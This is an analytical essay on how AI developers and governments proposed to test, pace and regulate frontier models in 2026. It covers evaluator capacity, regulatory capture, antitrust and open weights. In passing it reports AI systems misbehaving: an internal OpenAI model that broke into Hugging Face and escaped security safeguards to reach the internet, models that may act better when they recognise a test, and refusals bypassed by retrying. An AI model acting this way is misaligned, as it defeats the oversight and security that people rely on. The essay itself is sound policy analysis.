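Under the executive order, officials could ask the developer to wait, but the developer could refuse. It probably would not refuse, given what happened to Anthropic. If it did, the Commerce Department might turn to export controls again. The order has no procedure for deciding who is right about the finding, so the outcome would depend on negotiation.

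Under Anthropic's plan, the agency could act on the evaluator's finding even though the developer disagreed. But the evaluator would have to conclude that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe with its safeguards in place, which the developer disputes. Showing that the model can attack power stations would not be enough. The agency could then ask a court for an emergency order, and the model would probably miss its launch. Anthropic would need to fix the plan's wording, which refers to the risk from models "as deployed", because a developer could argue that the agency had no case until the model launched.

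OpenAI's plan would let the developer launch the model, but the developer would have to publish CAISI's finding and its own reasons for rejecting it. Publication would warn the power companies, and also potential attackers unless the developer left out the details. If CAISI wanted two more weeks to repeat the test but its legal deadline fell on the Friday, the developer would not have to wait.

In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, the standards body could only advise. In the compulsory stage, the developer of a model that failed testing could not sell it in the United States but could still sell it elsewhere. Hassabis doesn't describe an appeals process. If the body copied FINRA, the developer could appeal to the federal supervisor and then to a court, but this would take more than five days.

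If a rival had run the tests, the developer would say that the rival wanted to spoil its launch, and nobody outside the two companies would know whether to believe the accusation.

I think a short delay that a court can reverse is the best response to a finding this serious. If the testers were wrong, the developer would lose some weeks of sales, which is far less than the public could lose from the release of a model they were right about. OpenAI's approach is easier to defend for a closed model, which the developer can withdraw the next day, than for open weights, which it can't take back.

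### Capacity

All of the plans need skilled testers, and CAISI has had trouble keeping even a director. The administration replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Kahn reported that no one had given a reason, but that CAISI was thought to have lost influence in a struggle over which agencies should lead on AI. The executive order gives the main roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, and only a consulting role to the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of.

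If five developers each submitted six models a year and every review took 30 days, testers would have two or three models to examine at any one time, so the number of models is not the main difficulty. Khan thinks that with so few developers, a government team might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent than a network of private evaluators. Governments usually license private assessors when they have too much work to do themselves.

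Qualified testers are scarce. Khan notes that running tests on a finished model takes relatively little computing power, but the experts who can design them could earn much more at AI companies. Hassabis's plan addresses this best because the industry would pay, and he wants enough money to attract world-class staff. Anthropic admits that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist, so its six-month deadline for engaging an evaluator looks ambitious. It proposes public or pooled funding to help the group grow and would like a government agency to be able to do the evaluations eventually.

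### Dangers that are hard to measure

Testers can measure hacking ability by asking a model to break into a practice system, but loss of control and recursive self-improvement still have no accepted test. The executive order avoids this problem by covering only hacking, while OpenAI's plan leaves a gap in testing until CAISI develops the measurements.

Hassabis has a more awkward problem because his plan depends on models passing benchmarks. A score for deception may mean little if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, so the standards body might have to make only some tests compulsory at first, probably those for hacking and biological threats.

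Anthropic's evaluators could rely more on judgement. They would review the developer's whole argument that a model is safe and any evidence it left out. That would let them raise concerns about loss of control before anyone had agreed on how to measure the risk. But a developer could contest a judgement in court more easily than a score, so the agency might hesitate to act on the judgement.

A test before release also misses what companies do with models they only use internally. The OpenAI model responsible for most of the Hugging Face break-in was never going to be released, so neither the federal review nor Hassabis's pre-release tests would necessarily have covered it. Anthropic's plan would require developers to report on internal models that are substantially riskier than their public ones. Under OpenAI's plan, certified assessors would periodically examine internal use and progress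 towards self-improvement. Both are useful additions, and I expect them to matter more as AI does more of the research. An evaluator embedded in the company could go further.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. Critics of the developers' plans argue that a body that depends on the industry will be too lenient. They also argue that the leading companies will support strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Both charges could be true if the rules were expensive for newcomers but lenient on established companies.

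FINRA's record supports the charge of leniency. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, thinks its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year, though SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that litigate over securities, so it has some interest in finding fault, but FINRA's failure to label any brokerage is still hard to defend.

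Graham Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

Supporters of the idea have two main replies. The Cato Institute (2026) stresses that the SEC reviews FINRA's rules and keeps authority over the most important decisions. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking, so a private body that can update its tests quickly may be the best available option.

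Speed is a good reason to let such a body write the tests, but a weaker reason to let it decide whether a dangerous model goes on sale, since that decision concerns one model at a time and does not require new rules. Steele and the Cato Institute may disagree less than they seem to, as both want a public authority to remain in charge.

Hassabis wants a majority of the board to be independent, and wants its members to include winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. That would help, but FINRA's rules already require more public than industry members on its board, and this has not prevented the complaints above. Anthropic proposes more specific safeguards. Evaluators would have to disclose their financial ties to developers, and might have to wait before taking a job with one.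 The government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient.

A public agency can be captured too. The FAA, which Amodei takes as his model, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. CAISI could come to depend on AI developers in the same way. Under OpenAI's plan, it would develop measurements of self-improvement with the developers and use their data. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, and that this gives companies more lasting influence than the law does. She wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders check them and keep the final say over their content.

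Politicians can also pressure an agency. After Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while they put the order into effect, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. This is a particular problem for OpenAI's plan, which relies on publicity to make developers act on bad results. The developer itself would publish the findings, and if CAISI had to stay silent, nobody could point out what the developer had left out. Congress could prevent this by giving CAISI a legal right to publish.

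### The burden on smaller companies

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated approval process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. The companies reply that their plans exempt almost everyone else, and the details of those plans mostly support this.

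Anthropic's financial condition protects small companies best, but it would exempt a company that earned $400 million from AI and spent $900 million on research, no matter how dangerous its model was. Hassabis's benchmarks would cover that model, but they would also cover an equally capable one from a start-up with 20 employees. His approach therefore does more for safety but less for competition. His industry-funded body could easily reduce the burden by having large companies pay for tests of small companies' models.

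OpenAI does not say where its threshold would be or who would pay for the evaluations. Khan compares the threshold to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford the evaluations too. The delay could hurt a start-up more than the expense, since it may depend on a single launch, whereas Google has other products to sell while it waits.

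The secret federal framework may be the worst of these arrangements for newcomers, because a small company can't prepare for rules it has not seen. Its largest competitors have discussed those rules with the White House.

### Endorsements and progress by December 2026

Hassabis's plan won the widest praise. Nadella and Suleyman endorsed it, Altman called it "thoughtful", and Musk said it was a good starting point for discussion, according to Kahn. Even David Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent".

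This praise shows that the companies agree on outside testing, but they may agree on little else. OpenAI still opposes giving the tester a veto, and Anthropic wants a binding law from the start. The plan is also easy to praise because it begins as voluntary and requires nothing of anyone yet. Altman has separately proposed an international forum to certify countries and companies. The Center for American Progress is closer to Anthropic's position and wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to court review.

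The Trump administration took up the idea of a FINRA for AI within days of Hassabis's essay, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Kahn reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal and that the SEC would supervise the new body. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators, but its expertise is in financial markets. It would probably also need a new law before it could make AI developers join.

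Officials then drafted an executive order to create the body, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hassabis had hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely. The FRONTIER Act, which would combine licensed assessors with emergency powers to restrict a model, has not passed. In early December, American developers were therefore still working under the June order, and a company that disagreed with the government's testers had no established way to appeal.

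## Whether to slow development

By December 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had publicly supported slowing frontier AI development. Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it, and the Trump administration wanted companies to press ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed training a model. But the supporters had not agreed on how much to slow down, and no law required a slowdown.

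### Pausing, pacing and preparing to pace

A pause stops the training of more powerful models, either for a set time or until some condition is met. In March 2023, more than 1,100 people, including Musk, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, as Kahn (2023) reported for Fortune. A 2025 letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence and had more than 50,000 signatures when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

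Pacing lets training continue, but more slowly. Amodei describes it as ensuring that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators have time to confirm that they have done so. Preparing to pace, a weaker commitment, means developing the technical tools and agreements that would let rivals slow down together later. Someone could support it without wanting to slow down now.

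Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

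That is a good argument about alignment research, but extra time has other uses. In 2026, governments lacked trained evaluators, reliable tests and laws. They could have started work on all three in 2023 without a dangerous model to study.

### From Davos to the July letter

Hassabis and Amodei both said at Davos in January 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace. According to the dig.watch transcript of their session, Hassabis thought it might be good for society if AI arrived somewhat later than even he expected, though this would take coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline to his own. He thought they couldn't slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between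 him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work it out.

On 28 July, staff at frontier developers published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. It said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The letter had 1,134 signatures that day from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The count later passed 1,200 (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed it (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

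The letter did not ask anyone to slow down, which probably helped it attract people who disagreed about whether a slowdown was necessary yet. OpenAI backed it as a company but put the need for pacing "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Leo Gao, a signatory on OpenAI's technical staff, was much more alarmed. He compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and thought developers had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

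Altman's view lay between these. He said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against AI's new abilities.

### Amodei's three steps

In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (AI Safety Newsletter, issue 81). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

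Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) days later, on 12 September. One of his two reasons for changing his mind was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the models.

His other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. The damage was small, but he thinks a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because Anthropic and others have had similar but milder incidents, he wants every frontier developer to act as if the break-in had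 happened to it.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to this alone and called on governments to require it of others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
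3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

Vonk (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that only the first of the three steps was a promise. The other two were requests to companies and governments that Amodei does not control.

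Embedded evaluators would work inside the company, with a desk, an access badge and a laptop, and would do more than the assessors in most plans for pre-release testing. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. They could therefore notice a dangerous research model that the company never planned to release, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. They could also tell rivals whether a company that had promised to slow down was doing so, which Amodei considers the key to any agreement on pace.

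Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR has no such power over Anthropic. If its evaluators found a broken promise, they could report it, but Anthropic could ignore them or even withdraw their access. The objection is right about a voluntary arrangement but applies less to Amodei's full proposal, since he wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. For now, the main penalty for a company that breaks its word is embarrassment, which depends on how freely the evaluators can publish.

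### Who agreed and who did not

Three rival leaders endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied first, posting "Dario is right". He added that AGI was a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons but did not commit xAI to anything. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, although Berkowitz wrote that he had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

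Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He told employees only that OpenAI was considering slowing development. Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, was the most guarded. He called the direction correct but said, "The details need working through." *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Nadella also agreed the same day. Nadella's concern that a handful of entities should not control AI safety is hard to reconcile with a few companies setting the pace among themselves.

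Huang disagreed. If he is right that widely available models help defenders, slowing the field would also slow improvements to its defences. Zuckerberg considers safety each company's own responsibility, which implies that a company worried about its models should slow itself down and leave others alone. Staff at his company, Meta, had nevertheless signed the July letter.

Officials in Washington called the slowdown a hoax, according to Parekh. Sacks argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow their own development without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal would prove to be either an attempt at regulatory capture or election-season manipulation.

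Bengio thought the companies were doing too little. On 8 October he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded staff to quit. Amodei's theory of how Anthropic improves the industry supports the opposite conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He said that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

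Both men rely on the fact that frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers. Departures would slow a company down and embarrass it, but they would also leave decisions to colleagues who worry less about safety. Staying makes sense only for researchers who can change what the company does, and they may find it hard to know whether they can. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the recruiting effect is real but thinks it cannot justify Anthropic's approach. In his view, the company also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster, and even its best safety practices are badly inadequate.

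### Why one company will not slow alone

Anthropic has said that a pause by one lab alone would "change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes this remark as a reason to doubt Amodei's plan. Axios described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

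Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to slow down or race. The illustrative numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's result first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing, because racing wins it B's customers. If B races, A gets nothing by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both companies race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed.

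In this example, a company always gains 1 by racing instead of slowing, so slowing becomes the better choice if the expected penalty for racing is more than 1. A fine of 2 would be enough only if a company that raced had more than a 50% chance of getting caught. Embedded evaluators would raise that chance, so Amodei's first step makes his second more likely to work. But they would not create the fine, so Karpf's objection still applies.

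The dilemma also depends on a company wanting to race while its rival slows down. A company that expected to lose control of its own model might not want to. If racing alone were worth 2 instead of 4, each company would prefer to slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same. The companies would then need a way to check on each other, but no penalty for racing. Taken literally, Amodei's and Altman's warnings suggest that this version is more realistic, at least for the most dangerous stage of development.

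OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed training without an agreement. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would postpone the start of its next model's training from November until at least January. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

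Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a short delay costs a company less than the simple model implies. A long delay could be very different. A real agreement would also have to include Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, any of which could undermine it.

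### How much time a lead can buy

Even if every American company slowed down together, Chinese developers might not. Amodei concluded that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. If they slow down more than that, he wrote, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and create a significant national security risk.

If Chinese developers continue at full speed and American developers work at a fraction v of that speed, a lead of L months lasts for:

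L / (1 − v) months

If American developers worked at half speed, they would lose a six-month lead over their Chinese rivals in twelve months, because they would make six months of progress while their rivals made twelve. These figures are illustrative, but according to Parekh, Amodei says the actual lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

| American speed | How long a 6-month lead lasts | How long a 12-month lead lasts |
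|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 24 months | 48 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |
| Zero (a pause) | 6 months | 12 months |

In every case, the slowdown delays the United States in reaching a given level of AI by exactly its original lead. A gentler slowdown spreads the delay over a longer period but does not add to it. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but with a lead of six to twelve months, slowing American development could provide a year at most. Any further delay would require slowing China as well, either by agreement or through the export controls that Anthropic supports as a way to lengthen the lead.

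Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, disagrees with Amodei mainly on this point. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

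Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks careful development can make the risks "very small". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Lifland replies that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. If Lifland is right, Amodei's plan does not gain enough time to succeed, and the case for negotiating first becomes much stronger.

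The calculation may be too pessimistic. It assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, but a follower can learn from the leader's models, and a slower leader gives it less to copy. The calculation also treats every month of the lead as equally valuable. If AI research accelerates, the last few months could matter far more than the first, both for safety research and for military advantage. It might then be better to delay any slowdown until the most dangerous period. But developers would have to know when that period had begun, which may be difficult given that Anthropic's tests failed to predict even its own break-ins.

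Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether losing the lead would be as dangerous as Amodei thinks. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei never shows how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI that was powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

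Amodei could reply that both dangers are real and that his plan tries to balance them. That is reasonable, but the right balance depends on how large each danger is compared with the other. If a Chinese lead of a few months would matter little, the United States could slow down by more than its own lead, and Amodei's limit on slowing down would be a choice about how much risk to accept.

### Antitrust law

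American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on a slower pace. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now called. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). State legislators had urged the companies to negotiate a common pace, which would be much more explicit than public statements of support.

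The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that agree to improve their products slowly are agreeing to compete less, and their customers may get worse products for the same price. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

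Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

The plaintiffs still have to show that an agreement exists. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint needs more than similar behaviour and a bare claim of conspiracy. Three executives who praise an essay in public, without agreeing on a speed or date, have done less than the carmakers allegedly did. The suit looks weak if it rests only on those statements, but it would be much stronger if the companies met privately and fixed a limit on training, which is close to what Amodei's second step would require.

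Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right, because a company can lawfully delay its own model and companies can share many safety findings without agreeing to limit competition, while the waiver matters for a joint agreement to limit the pace of development. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Guidance would make ordinary cooperation legally safer, but it could not stop private plaintiffs from suing over an agreement on pace.

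Congress could avoid most of the antitrust problem by setting the pace of AI development itself. Companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another, and the courts generally protect companies that lobby together for one, even if it would reduce competition. This is a strong practical reason to pursue pacing through legislation, as Amodei's November essay does.

### Capture and lost benefits

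Sacks suspects that the companies want rules that protect them from competition. A slowdown could help whoever is ahead when it begins. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning that race. The company was also preparing to list its shares when Amodei published his September essay, and Karpf noted that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the listing. Karpf concludes that the industry cannot restrain itself and that government should restrain it.

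Amodei agrees that government should set binding rules, so he and his critics differ mainly over how far to trust him in designing them. Who gains from a limit on the pace of development depends on its design. If every company had to stop where it was, the leader would keep its position. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would hold back the leader while others caught up. Amodei's rules would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would be a poor way to keep out small rivals. Karpf's worry remains reasonable for rules that companies write among themselves, and a report cited by Lotz adds another reason for it: some Anthropic employees expect humanity to safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei rejects that idea, but the public has an interest in who decides such questions.

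Slower progress would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure. Around 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI could prevent half of those deaths, a six-month delay would result in about 15 million more deaths.

This is a very large number of deaths, but extinction would kill more than 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. These figures are rough illustrations, and anyone who thinks extinction is practically impossible, or that a delay would just give China the lead, will reject the comparison. Still, it shows that people who care equally about the benefits of AI can disagree about slowing down because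 they differ over whether the extra time would make AI safer.

People could still use existing models for medicine if frontier development slowed, which reduces the harm of delay. Rao (2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*. A serious accident could provoke a ban that delayed the benefits far longer than pacing would. This argument is plausible, especially since Sanders is already calling for a ban, but it assumes that pacing would prevent the accident.

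### The White House accord and the November essays

On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" with Trump. It commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg, who had opposed slowing down, attended and stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

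Amodei says the accord encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The White House and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a small start on his third step. Neither the evaluators nor the hotline limits how fast anyone develops AI.

His 30 November essay outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also mandate embedded evaluators and testing by government agencies or licensed assessors. The government could block training and internal use as well as public releases, which goes beyond Anthropic's earlier framework. Companies could not proceed with a model whose abilities crossed a set threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

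The outline also includes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. The company could keep using its older models for research during that time. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

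Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei said it might grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. No incident caused the delay to its next model, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

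Lifland's group modelled how much these measures would delay AI development. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing the next training run by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime.

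These estimates are very uncertain but a useful check on the headline numbers. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher, comparing AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and saying that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is worth having, partly as practice for a longer one. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research than rely on safety thresholds, because computing power is easier to measure and officials can argue indefinitely about whether a model is safe enough.

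Later the same day, OpenAI made its own proposal, in which Altman and Brockman called for shared safety standards and for limits, adjusted over time, on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies have not yet agreed on the scale of intelligence that such limits would require. Amodei credits OpenAI with a new metric based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but a model's skill at prediction may not show whether it is becoming dangerous.

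A day earlier, by contrast, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities, according to Constantin. Hassabis had endorsed pacing, but he no longer ran the lab. He also had a reservation about the details, so a company could support the idea while using AI to speed up its own research.

Amodei's outline is not yet a bill. Parekh (2026) reported in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing. Amodei wants any federal law to mainly set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas and companies still liable for harm they cause through carelessness. This conflicts with OpenAI's plan for a single national standard, so the two companies that have done most to promote pacing could support different bills.

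## Open models, chip exports and China

AI developers disagree about whether powerful AI is more dangerous when many people have it or when only a few do. Amodei fears that dangerous abilities will spread beyond anyone's control, so he wants mandatory tests of the most capable models before release. Zuckerberg and Huang are more worried that a few companies and governments will control AI, so they want it to be widely available. The dispute became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and that is nearly as capable as the best American models.

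### The case for limiting access

A capable model could help a small group do enormous damage, and defenders might not keep up. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei gave biology as his main example. He worries that a model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while preparing a defence would take years even if everything went well.

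Most safeguards also work only while the developer controls the model. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and fix weaknesses. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by trying again a few times.

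If testers discover after an open model's release that it can help make a weapon, nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Amodei therefore wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good".

Limiting access makes defenders depend on whoever holds the weights. A hospital that relied on Claude Fable 5 for its cyber defences in June 2026 would have lost the model overnight because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face used open models while dealing with its security breach. Attackers can also steal the weights of closed models, and outsiders may not notice when a closed model goes wrong. Amodei's tests would leave harmless open models available, but they would not help a defender who needed abilities that only a restricted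 model had.

### The case for wide access

Zuckerberg made the opposite case on 28 July in a Wall Street Journal article, and at greater length on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. His central claim is that people and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but that the courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

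He also expects defenders to have more resources than attackers. The police and the armed forces would have more computing power than a criminal, so they could get more out of the same model. He thinks relying on a single benevolent superintelligence is a mistake, because people's values conflict and no system could serve all of them. On this view, the most dangerous thing a company could do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself.

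The lawyer example works because each side's lawyer can answer the other's. Biology is different because a second person who can design a virus doesn't protect anyone from the first. Cybersecurity is in between, because defenders can fix the flaws a model finds, but attackers can still exploit anyone who is slow to install the patch.

Zuckerberg accepts that biology needs separate treatment. He would control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of new medicines, and change his approach if harmful cases began to appear. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so. This is somewhat reassuring, but waiting for harmful cases is a poor plan for open weights, because by then the model would already be on computers worldwide.

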